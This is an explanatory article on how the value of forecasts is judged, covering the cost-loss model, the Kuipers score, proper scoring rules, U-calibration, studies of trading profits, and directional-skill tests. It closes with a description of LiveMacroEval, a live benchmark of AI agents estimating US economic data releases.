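When protection costs 50, the two kinds of forecast are worth the same, because the user's threshold is 50%, which is also the line between "storm" and "no storm". They are worth the same at every other threshold between 20% and 60%, because all these users want to protect only on the ten most dangerous days. When protection costs 5 or 70, a user who acts on the more likely outcome does worse than one who ignores the forecast.

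A user who knows the forecaster's record can avoid that mistake. In this record, "storm" means a 60% chance of a storm, and "no storm" means 9 in 90, or 10%. With these probabilities attached, the directional forecast is a calibrated probability forecast with only two values. It can help anyone whose threshold for acting is between 10% and 60%, but it shouldn't change anyone else's decision. Relabelling still cannot separate the 2% days from the 20% days.

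### The Kuipers score and Merton's condition

*Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, expresses the value of a forecast as a share of what perfect foresight would save. Let θ be the user's threshold C/L, b the base rate of storms, H the share of storms that the forecaster warned of, and F the share of calm days on which she gave a false alarm. (Meteorologists call H the "hit rate", but it leaves out the calm days and so differs from directional accuracy.) The relative value is then

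V = [min(θ, b) − θF(1 − b) + Hb(1 − θ) − b] / [min(θ, b) − θb].

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing has a value of 0. For a user whose threshold equals the base rate, the formula reduces to H − F, which is the *Kuipers score*, also called the Peirce skill score. In the storm example, the directional forecast has H = 6/15 and F = 4/85, so its Kuipers score is 0.35. The user with a threshold of 15% saves 450 of a possible 1,275, which is also 0.35.

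The Kuipers score gives a directional forecast's relative value to the user who gains the most from it. Other users gain less by this measure, and the shopkeeper with a threshold of 10% gets nothing from a forecast that scores 0.35.

Granger and Pesaran's 2000 paper connects the Kuipers score with tests that finance researchers use to detect skill in predicting the market. These tests go back to Merton's *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I* (1981), which analysed forecasters who predict whether stocks will beat bonds but not by how much. Suppose a forecaster is right in a share u of the periods when stocks win and a share d of the periods when they don't. Her forecasts have value only if u + d is greater than 1. Since F is 1 − d, this means the Kuipers score, u − F, must be positive.

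Let u be the share of rises that a forecaster correctly predicts, and d the share of falls. If u + d = 1, she is as likely to say "up" before a fall as before a rise, so her forecast doesn't change the odds and nobody should pay for it. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance Part II*, compare a forecaster who always says "up" to a stopped clock. Her u is 1 and her d is 0, so her forecasts are worthless however often stocks rise. Now suppose stocks rise in 80% of months, and a forecaster correctly predicts 40% of the rises and 80% of the falls. She is right only 48% of the time, but u + d is 1.2. When she says "up", the chance of a rise goes from 80% to 89%, and when she says "down", the chance of a fall goes from 20% to 25%. A sum below 1 is also informative to a user who knows to do the opposite of what the forecaster says.

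Merton's condition assumes that the chance of a correct call doesn't depend on the size of the move. This assumption fails for a forecaster who predicts many small falls but misses the crashes, and her clients can lose money even if u + d is well above 1. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) argues that directional forecasts are a useful basis for judging economic value if the loss function accounts for the size of the actual moves as well as their sign. The magnitude-weighted hit rate accounts for both.

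The condition also suits investors better than shopkeepers. An investor who can move a little money between stocks and bonds can profit from a small change in the odds, but a shopkeeper who must either put up the shutters or leave them down gains only if the forecast moves the probability past the point where she would change her decision.

### Every proper score is an average over users

In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) imagine a coastal town with fishermen and restaurant owners. A fisherman caught at sea in a storm may lose his boat or his life, so he stays ashore when the chance of a storm exceeds 25%. A restaurant owner who sends her staff home for a storm that never comes loses a day's profit, so she sends them home only when the chance exceeds 75%. Both can use the same published probability. If it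 is 50%, he stays ashore and she opens with a full staff.

To score that probability for a whole town, we can add up the losses of its residents. Measure each user's loss against perfect foresight and divide it by L. A false alarm then costs a user with threshold θ exactly θ, and a missed storm costs 1 − θ. After a forecast of p, everyone with a threshold below p protects and everyone with a higher threshold does not. If w(θ) is the weight on users with threshold θ, the total penalty is

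∫₀ᵖ θ w(θ) dθ if no storm comes, and ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ if one does.

Schervish proved in 1989 that, subject to technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events has this form. The score is strictly proper if it gives some weight to users at every threshold. Choosing a proper score therefore means deciding how much weight to give users at each threshold.

The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight, w(θ) = 2, and the integrals come to p² and (1 − p)², which are the Brier penalties. The log score has w(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which grows without limit as θ approaches 0% or 100%, and the integrals come to −ln(1 − p) and −ln p. Users with a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much as users at 50%, so the log score penalizes a small error near 1% much more heavily than the same error near 50%. Directional accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%, so it measures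 value only to people for whom a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad.

The Brier score can be expressed in money. Suppose many shopkeepers each stand to lose 100 in a storm, and their costs of protection are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over the 100 days, the honest probabilities have a Brier score of 0.098, and shopkeepers who use them pay on average 489 more than they would with perfect foresight. A forecaster who says 15% every day has a Brier score of 0.1275, and the extra cost is 638. A forecaster who rounds each honest probability to 0% or 100% has a Brier score of 0.13, and the extra cost is 650, although her directional accuracy is 87%, compared with 85% for the forecaster who always says 15%.

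Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) proposed the *beta family* of scores, in which two numbers, α and β, determine where the weight lies. Turtel and colleagues, who used two of these scores to train models, write the weight as

w(θ) = θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Putting this weight into the two integrals gives the score as a penalty. With α = β = 1 the weight is flat, which gives half the Brier score. Beta(2,8) peaks at a threshold of 12.5% and has 98% of its weight below 50%, so it suits users for whom missed events are much worse than false alarms. Beta(8,8) has about 97% of its weight between 25% and 75%. If both numbers grow together without limit, all the weight moves to 50% and the score approaches directional accuracy.

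The table shows how heavily each score weights users at three thresholds, compared with users whose threshold is 50%. The spherical score, another strictly proper score, is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Score | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
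| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | less than 0.0001 |
| Beta(8,8) | less than 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Directional accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why the weights should be symmetric around 50%, as they are in the Brier, log and spherical scores. One of their examples is deciding whether to admit an imported species that may be invasive. Wrongly calling the species safe mostly harms the public, while wrongly calling it dangerous harms the importer, but a symmetric score weights the two errors alike.

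For forecasts of quantities, the thresholds behind squared error are like prices. Ehm and colleagues describe an investor who can pay θ for an unknown revenue. Without taxes, she should invest when the mean forecast is above θ. Suppose an investment has equal chances of gaining 3 and losing 2. Its mean is +0.5, so she should invest if she pays no tax. If she pays half of any profit in tax and can't deduct losses, she expects 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25 and should refuse. With this tax, she needs to know how much of the mean comes from gains and how much from losses, which even an accurate forecast of the mean doesn't show.

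### When users disagree about two honest forecasters

Two honest, calibrated forecasters can suit different people. Suppose a storm-spotter recognizes the ten most dangerous days in the storm example but can't tell the other 90 apart. She says 60% on the ten days and 10% on the rest. A calm-spotter recognizes only the 50 safest days. He says 2% on those days and 28% on the other 50, which have 14 storms.

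| Forecaster | Directional accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Cost to a user when protection costs 10 | Cost when protection costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-spotter | 87% | 0.105 | −0.360 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Calm-spotter | 85% | 0.111 | −0.345 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Full probabilities | 87% | 0.098 | −0.316 | 600 | 1,400 |

The Brier score ranks the storm-spotter above the calm-spotter, and the log score reverses that order, even though both scores are strictly proper and both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The log score gives more weight to users with low thresholds, who benefit from knowing which days are safe enough to leave the shutters down.

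Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss of each forecaster's users against the threshold, a chart they call a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's line is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well for every user and on every proper score. The two spotters' lines cross at 20%. Users with thresholds between 2% and 20% do better with the calm-spotter, those between 20% and 60% do better with the storm-spotter, and the rest do equally well with either.

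The full probabilities are at least as useful to everyone as either spotter's forecasts. Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that this holds generally when one forecaster knows everything another knows and both make ideal use of their information. In practice, forecasters nearly always know different things or make poor use of what they know, and then their ranking can depend on the choice of score.

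### Calibrated probabilities for unknown users

A forecaster can't know the threshold at which each reader of her forecasts will act. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) examines what she can promise them all. It assumes that each reader believes the stated probability and takes the action that would be best if it were true. A reader's *regret* is how much less they earn in total than if they had relied on the base rate every time.

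A good Brier score doesn't guarantee low regret. In the paper's example, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score of 0.2 beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Suppose a user has to bet on every event. A bet on "yes" wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on "no" wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so he should bet on "yes" whenever the chance is above 10%. If he uses the base rate, he always bets on "yes" and earns 0.4 per event on average. If he trusts the forecaster, he earns only 0.3, because he bets on "no" whenever she says 0%, and one in five of those bets loses 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the base rate's score and still leave some users worse off by a fixed amount per event.

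Calibration does protect users. If a user's gains and losses on each decision lie between −1 and 1, her total regret is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. The forecaster in the example could replace 100% with 80% and 0% with 20%. Both new forecasts are above the bettor's 10% threshold, so he would bet on "yes" every time and earn 0.4 again.

This is a strong argument for calibration in public forecasts, but calibration guarantees only that users won't lose by trusting the forecaster. Users also need resolution. A forecaster who states the base rate every day provides the same guarantee but helps nobody. Both spotters are perfectly calibrated, yet choosing the wrong one costs the first shopkeeper 400.

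Users also don't need exact calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for each of a series of coin flips, and someone moves each forecast a tiny, different distance towards the actual result. Each stated probability now occurs only once, so its observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Unless the evaluator groups nearby forecasts, the calibration error is very large, even though no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define *U-calibration error* as the largest total regret under any bounded proper score. An evaluator can estimate it to within a factor of two by checking scores that each put all their weight on a single threshold.

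U-calibration is also easier to guarantee than ordinary calibration. Even if an adversary chooses the events, an algorithm can keep expected U-calibration error over T forecasts from growing faster than the square root of T. No algorithm can guarantee this for ordinary calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as T to the power 0.528. When there are more than two possible outcomes, as in an election with several candidates, calibrating the forecasts for each outcome separately no longer protects every user, so the forecaster must consider all the probabilities together.

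### A score fitted to a known user

A developer who knows the user and her costs may do better by fitting the forecasts to her. Suppose the developer can build only one forecaster, either the storm-spotter or the calm-spotter. The storm-spotter has the better Brier score, but the shopkeeper with a threshold of 10% pays 1,000 if she uses it and 600 if she uses the calm-spotter. A developer choosing by her costs would therefore build the calm-spotter. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't settle the choice.

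Elliott and colleagues show that, with enough data, fitting a statistical model with any strictly proper score recovers the true probabilities if the model can represent them. If the model has the wrong form, some of its forecasts will be wrong, and the score used to fit it determines which ones. In one of their simulations, the log-odds of an event rise with the square root of a predictor x, but the model assumes that they rise in proportion to x. When x is 2, the true probability is 80%. Their estimates imply a forecast of 70% if the model is fitted with the log score and 76% if it is fitted with the Brier score. A user who acts only when the probability is above 75% would therefore make the right decision only with the Brier forecast. Replacing the log score with another symmetric score changed as many as 15% of some users' decisions in one simulation and 17.5% in another.

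It is also easier to tell whether a probability is above 10% than to estimate it exactly. *Predicting Binary Outcomes* proposes fitting a model directly to the decision maker's utility, and finds in simulations that this can classify cases better than standard logit models, which estimate the probability first.

But a forecast fitted to a single threshold may be useless to people who act at other thresholds. If the score puts all its weight on 10%, the forecaster has no reason to distinguish 11% from 99%, a distinction the fisherman and restaurant owner both need. A beta score is a reasonable compromise when the developer knows roughly where the users' thresholds lie. Beta(2,8) concentrates on low thresholds but is still strictly proper, so the forecaster still does best by reporting her honest probability.

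### Unknown costs, limited actions and forecasts that change events

People often don't know their own thresholds. They may overlook, for example, that when protection prevents only part of a loss, C should be divided by that part, as explained in *Relative Economic Value Score*, a documentation page for the forecast-evaluation software `scores`. If shutters costing 10 save only 40 of the 100 that a storm would cost, the shopkeeper's threshold is 25% instead of 10%, and she should no longer protect on the 20% days. Smaller mistakes may not matter. The forecasts in the storm example lead to the same decisions at any threshold between 2% and 20%.

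Users differ in how much they could lose, as well as in their thresholds. The weighted average counts a kiosk and a container port equally if they have the same C/L, although the port may lose a thousand times as much in a storm. To measure the total benefit to a town, an evaluator would have to give the port a thousand times the weight, and would need to know who uses the forecast and what they have at risk.

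Good probabilities can be worth less to someone who can act only a limited number of times. If the shopkeeper in the first example can afford only ten days of protection, she will choose the ten days at 60% and pay a total of 1,000, whether she has the probabilities or only the word "storm". If she can afford 30 days, the probabilities let her add 20 of the 20% days, for a total of 800. With only the directional forecast, she has to pick the 20 extra days at random from the remaining 90, for an average total of 1,000. With either budget, she needs only the order of the days from most to least dangerous, so a forecaster who said 90%, 50% and 5% would serve her equally well despite being badly calibrated.

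Trading costs limit action similarly. Granger and Pesaran's 2000 paper discusses when investors can exploit predictable stock returns despite these costs. If a trade costs 0.3% and the expected gain is 0.2%, knowing the direction doesn't justify the trade.

The cost-loss problem also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. This is true of a storm, which putting up shutters can't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume that all outcomes are fixed before the first forecast. But a forecast can help cause a bank run. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster publishes a probability of 5%, but publishing 95% would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and raise the chance to 95%. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated, and both have the same expected Brier score (0.0475) and log score, but the depositors would much prefer the forecast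 of 5%.

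## Track records of economic forecasters and simulated trading profits

Firms pay for professional economic forecasts that, on the usual error measures, are often hardly better than a free naive model, such as one that predicts no change. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, tried to explain why profit-maximizing firms buy them anyway. They argued that squared and absolute errors may have little to do with the money a forecast makes, and they checked this by calculating the profits from trading on the forecasts.

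Leitch and Tanner studied forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, trading profits had no significant correlation with root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error). The correlation often had the wrong sign, with larger errors accompanying larger profits. Directional accuracy did correlate significantly with profit, and Leitch and Tanner suggested using it when an evaluator can't observe profits. They also warned that, if the results were robust, least-squares regression might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour, since it minimizes squared error.

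Short-term interest rates are relatively easy to forecast. *The reliability of interest rate forecasts in the Asia Pacific region* (2018) counts around 50 studies of survey-based interest-rate forecasts over 40 years. Only a few studies found the forecasts largely reliable, and those studies mostly concerned central banks' base rates or short-term market rates.

Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, applied the same idea to gross national product (GNP). In two decades of evaluations, professional forecasts had appeared little better than a no-change forecast or an ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series from its own past. The professionals beat these alternatives on directional accuracy, which had no systematic relationship with the error measures used in the earlier studies. The paper used directional accuracy as a stand-in for profit because the two had been correlated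 for interest rates. But nobody can buy or sell GNP, and a firm that uses a GNP forecast to plan production also needs to know the size of the change.

### Currencies, hogs, corn and soybeans

Research on currency trading found a similar result. Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, estimated three models for 45 currency pairs and found that profit correlated more strongly with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. They also point out that getting the direction right is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is that currencies pay different rates of interest. Suppose a currency pays 3 percentage points more interest than another. A trader who buys it expecting a 1% rise still makes about 2% if it falls by 1%, and a trader who correctly predicts the fall and sells it loses about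 2%.

Dorfman and McIntosh compared ways of choosing among three sources of quarterly hog-price forecasts: an economic model, a time-series model and experts at the University of Missouri. In each of 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992, they traded one futures contract in the direction predicted by whichever source had done best over the previous four quarters. Choosing the source with the lowest squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter after trading costs, compared with $669 for choosing the one with the highest past profit. Choosing by past profit minus a penalty for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty.

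The profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, so each average has a standard error of about $260. The gap of $328 between the first two methods is therefore weak evidence. The experiment also didn't include a trader who chose sources by directional accuracy, so it counts against squared error but doesn't show that choosing that way would have done better.

In another part of the study, Dorfman and McIntosh generated artificial corn and soybean forecasts that got the direction right on a chosen share of days. They simulated 5,000 years of daily trading at each level of accuracy. The table gives the value of a year of these forecasts in 1988 to a trader who cares very little about risk.

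| Directional accuracy | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 80% | $19,693 | $69,350 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

At 50% accuracy, the trader's loss comes mostly from paying $50 each time she changes position, which she does on about 125 of the 250 days. At 55%, she makes money on soybeans but not on corn. Directional accuracy can rank forecasters of one market by expected profit in this simulation because Dorfman and McIntosh assigned the correct calls at random across large and small moves, whereas a real forecaster may be right mainly on the small ones.

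Studies of this kind also differ in what they mean by a statistically better forecast. Arnold (2014), in *Forecasting US Bond Returns*, summarizes a comparison of two models of returns on US Treasury futures. The model with three predictive factors made more trading profit, but the model with two was statistically superior in that it had more stable coefficients and fewer problems with correlated variables. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about squared error.

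### How much the trading rule explains

Leitch and Tanner's result is weaker because some correlation between directional accuracy and profit is automatic. A trader who buys or sells one unit based on the sign of the forecast gains the size of the actual move if the direction is right and loses it if the direction is wrong, regardless of how large a move was forecast.

Acar (1993), in *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting*, calculated the correlation between directional accuracy and trading profit when forecasts have no skill. Suppose price changes X are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and nobody can predict them. Let D be +1 when the forecast has the right sign and −1 when it has the wrong one. The trader's profit is then D × |X|. Since the forecasts have no skill, D averages zero and is independent of |X|, so its covariance with profit is the average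 of |X|, which is σ√(2/π). Dividing this by the standard deviations of D and profit, which are 1 and σ, gives a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80.

A high correlation between directional accuracy and profit therefore doesn't show that any forecaster had skill. For squared error, Acar's correlation is

−(2/√π) × √v / (1 + v),

where v is the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the price changes. It is strongest at v = 1, when it equals −0.56. Acar then treats a popular trading signal, which compares today's price with its average over recent days, as a forecast of the next price change. With a two-day average the correlation is −0.56, but with a five-day average it is −0.20 and with a 100-day average −0.002. The longer averages do badly because their signals are on the wrong scale. By the formula, the five-day signal has a variance about 30 times that of the price changes.

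These correlations compare different periods for one forecaster, so they are also affected by volatility, which produces large errors for everyone. Comparing many forecasters over the same long run of periods removes that effect. If their worthless forecasts are independent and equally variable, the correlation of profit with squared error is −0.65 at v = 1 and approaches −0.80 as the forecasts get smaller. Squared error can then track profit about as well as the hit rate does. It tracks profit less well when some forecasters exaggerate more than others, because exaggeration raises squared error without changing a one-unit trader's profit.

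For forecasters with real skill, too, the hit rate and the one-unit trader's expected profit don't depend on the scale of the forecasts. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) derives an expected hit rate of ½ + arcsin(r)/π when forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, centred on zero and have correlation r. In Acar's analysis, the trader's expected profit is σr√(2/π), where σ is the market's volatility. Rescaling the forecasts to be calibrated gives them an expected squared error of σ²(1 − r²).

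| Correlation r | Hit rate | Expected profit per trade | Reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 0.04σ | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 0.08σ | 1% |
| 0.2 | 56.4% | 0.16σ | 4% |
| 0.4 | 63.1% | 0.32σ | 16% |

Under these assumptions, all three measures rank calibrated forecasters with some skill in the same order. The table also suggests why firms buy forecasts, which puzzled Leitch and Tanner. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.1 reduces squared error by only 1%, so an evaluator may well conclude that a naive model does about as well. But a trader who can make many cheap trades may still find the forecasts worth buying.

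When two forecasts differ only slightly in squared error, the one with the lower error can also earn less. In one of Acar's examples, a price drifts upwards by 5% a year and has a daily volatility of 0.7%. Someone who predicts a drift of 20% has a squared error about 0.7% above the minimum, but still buys and earns the full profit. Someone who predicts −5% has a squared error only 0.3% above the minimum, but sells and loses money. In another example, where trends in a price gradually die out, a forecaster who greatly overestimated how long they last increased squared error by 0.10% and gave up 35% of the available profit, while one who greatly underestimated it increased squared error by 0.60% and gave up 24%.

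Acar therefore thinks Leitch and Tanner went too far in saying that profits may not be related to the size of the error. For normally distributed returns, the forecaster that minimizes squared error also maximizes the one-unit trader's expected profit, although any positive multiple of its forecasts earns the same. Because nobody knows the true model in practice, Acar concludes that squared error is a poor guide to profit.

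### Fixed stakes and variable stakes

Defenders of directional accuracy can reply that many real decisions resemble the one-unit trade. A fund may have to decide whether to hold a stock or bet against it, with the size of the position fixed by its risk limits. *Task-Based Learning via Task-Oriented Prediction Network with Applications in Finance* (2019) describes a forecasting task with payoffs of this kind, set by "business judgement". A forecast on the correct side of consensus earned $5.00, and one on the wrong side cost $6.11. A forecast that also got the size roughly right earned another $2.22. Direction accounts for most of the money, but the bonus for size lowers the hit rate a forecaster needs to break even from 55% to 46% if every correct call earns it.

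The result changes if the trader adjusts her position to the forecast. Suppose she buys F units when the forecast is F (or sells them if F is negative), and bears a cost for risk equal to half the square of her position. If the price then changes by X, her gain is

FX − ½F² = ½X² − ½(X − F)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, so the forecaster with the lowest squared error over any run of periods earns her the most. The correlation between squared error and her gains is exactly −1. The table shows both rules applied to the four imaginary forecasters from the first example, where A and B faced changes of +1, +1 and −4, and C and D faced +1, −1, +1 and −1.

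| Forecaster | Hit rate | Mean squared error | Profit from trading one unit | Gain from trading F units, after the cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 6.92 | −2 | −1.4 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 1.83 | +2 | +6.3 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 4 | +4 | −6 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C's forecasts are three times too large. C is still the best forecaster in the table for a trader with fixed stakes, but the worst for a trader who sets her stakes by the size of the forecasts. If the second trader divided C's forecasts by three, she would gain 2 instead of losing 6. Leitch and Tanner's finding therefore supports directional accuracy as a measure for people who make fixed bets, but doesn't show that profit in general depends on direction.

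Even for fixed bets, the plain hit rate isn't the best available score, since it ranks A above B. In the simplest version of the losses that Blaskowitz and Herwartz recommend in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, a correct call earns the size of the move and a wrong call loses it. The total is then exactly the one-unit trader's profit, which equals

total movement × (2 × magnitude-weighted hit rate − 1).

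For B, that is 6 × (2 × 4/6 − 1) = 2. The user can also assign different values to rises and falls if her costs differ. Blaskowitz and Herwartz show that such losses are more robust to outlying forecasts than traditional ones, because an absurd number counts only as a call of "up" or "down". This robustness is a drawback for traders who size positions by the forecast, since acting on the absurd number may ruin them. Blaskowitz and Herwartz present the measure as a complement to squared error.

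### Hit rates in a rising series

If an economy grows in 88% of quarters, a forecaster who always predicts growth will be right 88% of the time but will never warn of a recession. Directional forecasts of stock prices have the same problem. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) investigated a project in which a version of TimesFM, an AI model for predicting time series, seemed to get the direction of share prices right about 80% of the time, based on only about 45 test cases. When Cheung repeated the test on a much larger set of stocks over 128 trading days, the model was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time.

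Cheung's sample included only stocks that were in a major index at the end of the period. This excludes companies that had dropped out, which inflates the share of rises. The comparison is still fair in that both forecasters faced the same cases. But subtracting the score of "always up" can undervalue a forecaster who is good at predicting falls. Suppose a forecaster has the following record over 100 quarters.

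| | Economy grew | Economy shrank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "growth" | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Forecast "decline" | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The forecaster is right in 88 quarters, no more than someone who always predicts growth would be, but she warns of two thirds of the declines. Two standard tests detect her skill.

The *Henriksson-Merton test* treats rises and falls separately. She called 80 of 88 growth quarters correctly (91%) and 8 of 12 declines (67%). The two shares add up to 1.58, well above the 1 that Merton's condition requires. To see whether luck could explain this, the test holds the totals in the table fixed and asks how often 16 randomly placed warnings would catch at least eight of the 12 declines. The probability of catching exactly k is

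C(12, k) × C(88, 16 − k) / C(100, 16),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for k from 8 to 12 gives about 0.000025, or one chance in 40,000. A forecaster who always says "growth" shows no skill on this test.

The *Pesaran-Timmermann test*, from 1992, compares the forecaster's overall hit rate with the rate expected if her calls were unrelated to the outcomes. She says "growth" 84% of the time and the economy grows 88% of the time, so chance would give her 0.84 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.12 = 75.8%. Her actual hit rate is 88%, which is 12.2 percentage points higher. Dividing that gap by its standard error, 2.37 points, gives a test statistic of 5.1. In a large sample, a forecaster without skill would get a statistic above 1.64 only 5% of the time. The forecaster who always says "growth" also has a hit rate of 88%, but chance would give the same rate, so the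 gap is zero.

*Qualitative Forecast Evaluation* (McIntosh and Dorfman, 1991) used the Henriksson-Merton test on seven sets of hog-price forecasts. The price rose in eight of the 12 periods and fell in four. The table shows four of the sets, with "always up" for comparison.

| Forecast | Hit rate | Rises called correctly (of 8) | Falls called correctly (of 4) | Probability of doing at least as well by chance |
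|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 67% | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Econometric model | 67% | 6 | 2 | 41% |
| Experts | 67% | 4 | 4 | 14% |
| Two-period adaptive combination | 75% | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| Average of three forecasts | 75% | 5 | 4 | 7% |

McIntosh and Dorfman give the hit rate of "always up" as 75%, but eight out of 12 is 67%. The experts have slightly stronger evidence of skill than the adaptive combination despite a lower hit rate, because they caught every fall. None of the results is significant at the 5% level. With so few cases, an evaluator should use the exact Henriksson-Merton probability. The Pesaran-Timmermann test uses a large-sample approximation, which would give a probability of 1.5% instead of 7% for the average of three forecasts.

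### What the tests leave out

Both tests ignore the size of the errors. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a guide for university teachers, compares two artificial forecasts of the same kind of series over 100 periods. The first has a mean squared error of 11 and a Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of 0.75, so it shows no significant directional skill. The second gets all 100 directions right, which gives a statistic of 10.05, but its mean squared error is 44,558. A trader with fixed stakes should prefer the second forecast, while someone who needs an accurate estimate of the series' value should prefer the first.

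Dividing forecasts into more categories doesn't fully solve this. In *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, Eransus and Novales (2014) sort 100 outcomes into large falls, small falls, small rises and large rises. One hypothetical model always gets the sign wrong, and another always gets it right but confuses large moves with small ones. Both get the same Pesaran-Timmermann statistic, because it counts only forecasts in exactly the right category.

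Eransus and Novales propose letting the user set a penalty for every combination of forecast and outcome, then testing whether the average penalty is lower than it would be if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. In their example, the penalty is 0 for the correct category, 1 for the wrong size and 2 or 3 for the wrong sign. The model with the right signs averages 1 and the model with the wrong signs averages 2.5, while unrelated forecasts would average 1.5, so only the first model is useful to this user. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) offers another test for people who care about the return on an investment as well as its direction.

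The standard tests also treat every period as separate evidence, an assumption that economic data violate. Recessions last for several quarters, so the 12 declines in the example might be only four recessions of three quarters each. A forecaster could catch several declines by repeating one lucky warning. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, found in simulations that the Pesaran-Timmermann test and similar methods detect skill too often when observations depend on earlier ones. They propose a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how large the test statistic would be by chance.

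Another common mistake is to conclude from an insignificant test that a forecaster has no skill. Acar found that tests based on the percentage of correct directions have very little power when returns are only slightly predictable. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.05, a forecaster needs almost 4,000 independent forecasts for the expected hit rate to be two standard errors above 50%. An insignificant test on a few dozen quarters therefore provides little evidence about whether a forecaster has skill.

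Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, developed one test for cases in which missing an extreme event is especially costly and another for small samples with dependent observations. Bürgi applied them to predictions of the euro-dollar exchange rate in the German ifo Institute's World Economic Survey. The predictions were accurate and profitable in some cases but didn't beat a simple time-series model. Other methods may do better on the same exchange rate. *Forecasting errors, directional accuracy and profitability of currency trading* found that combining forecasts from several models helped improve on benchmark trading strategies, and its tests allowed for the risk of finding a profitable rule by chance after trying many.

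Bürgi also examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Philadelphia Federal Reserve collects economists' predictions for the US economy. Up to two quarters ahead, the economists' directional skill came largely from more ordinary quarters rather than from extreme values, so a good overall record does not guarantee that they will warn of a deep recession.

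## Live tests of AI estimates of economic releases

Economists made their archived forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so researchers can score them years later. Asking a language model today to forecast inflation in 2022 is a weaker test, because its training data may include the answer. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models recall some recent statistics precisely. The models also make errors about release dates, so for any given past date they are likely to treat some unpublished figures as already available.

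Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. In an example from *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a model had to forecast inflation for July 2009 from data available on 15 August 2008, but its explanation mentioned a sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. A live test avoids this problem by collecting every estimate before the official release. LiveMacroEval, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark for AI estimates of US statistics, works this way.

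### How LiveMacroEval scores an estimate

The benchmark covers sixteen indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, retail sales, payrolls, unemployment and home sales. Four AI agents with web search estimated each figure every hour, from the last week of the month it covered until its release. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, which have all since been superseded by newer models. The main test covered figures for November 2025 to March 2026. Zhao and colleagues compared the agents with the Bloomberg consensus, five models from regional Federal Reserve banks and an ARIMA model.

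An agent that copied the consensus would tie with it, so Zhao and colleagues checked for copying. The agents' final estimates typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of past surprises, and the gap didn't shrink as the release approached.

The main score, the *LiveMacro score*, measures squared error in predicting the stock market's reaction. A *surprise* is the published figure minus the consensus, divided by the standard deviation of past surprises in that indicator. Zhao and colleagues used 2,163 release times from 2010 to 2025 to estimate how far stock-index futures move per unit of surprise, from five minutes before a release to 30 minutes after it. When inflation came in one unit above the consensus, futures fell by about 0.11%. For each new release, the researchers treat an agent's last estimate as the published figure and calculate the market move it implies.

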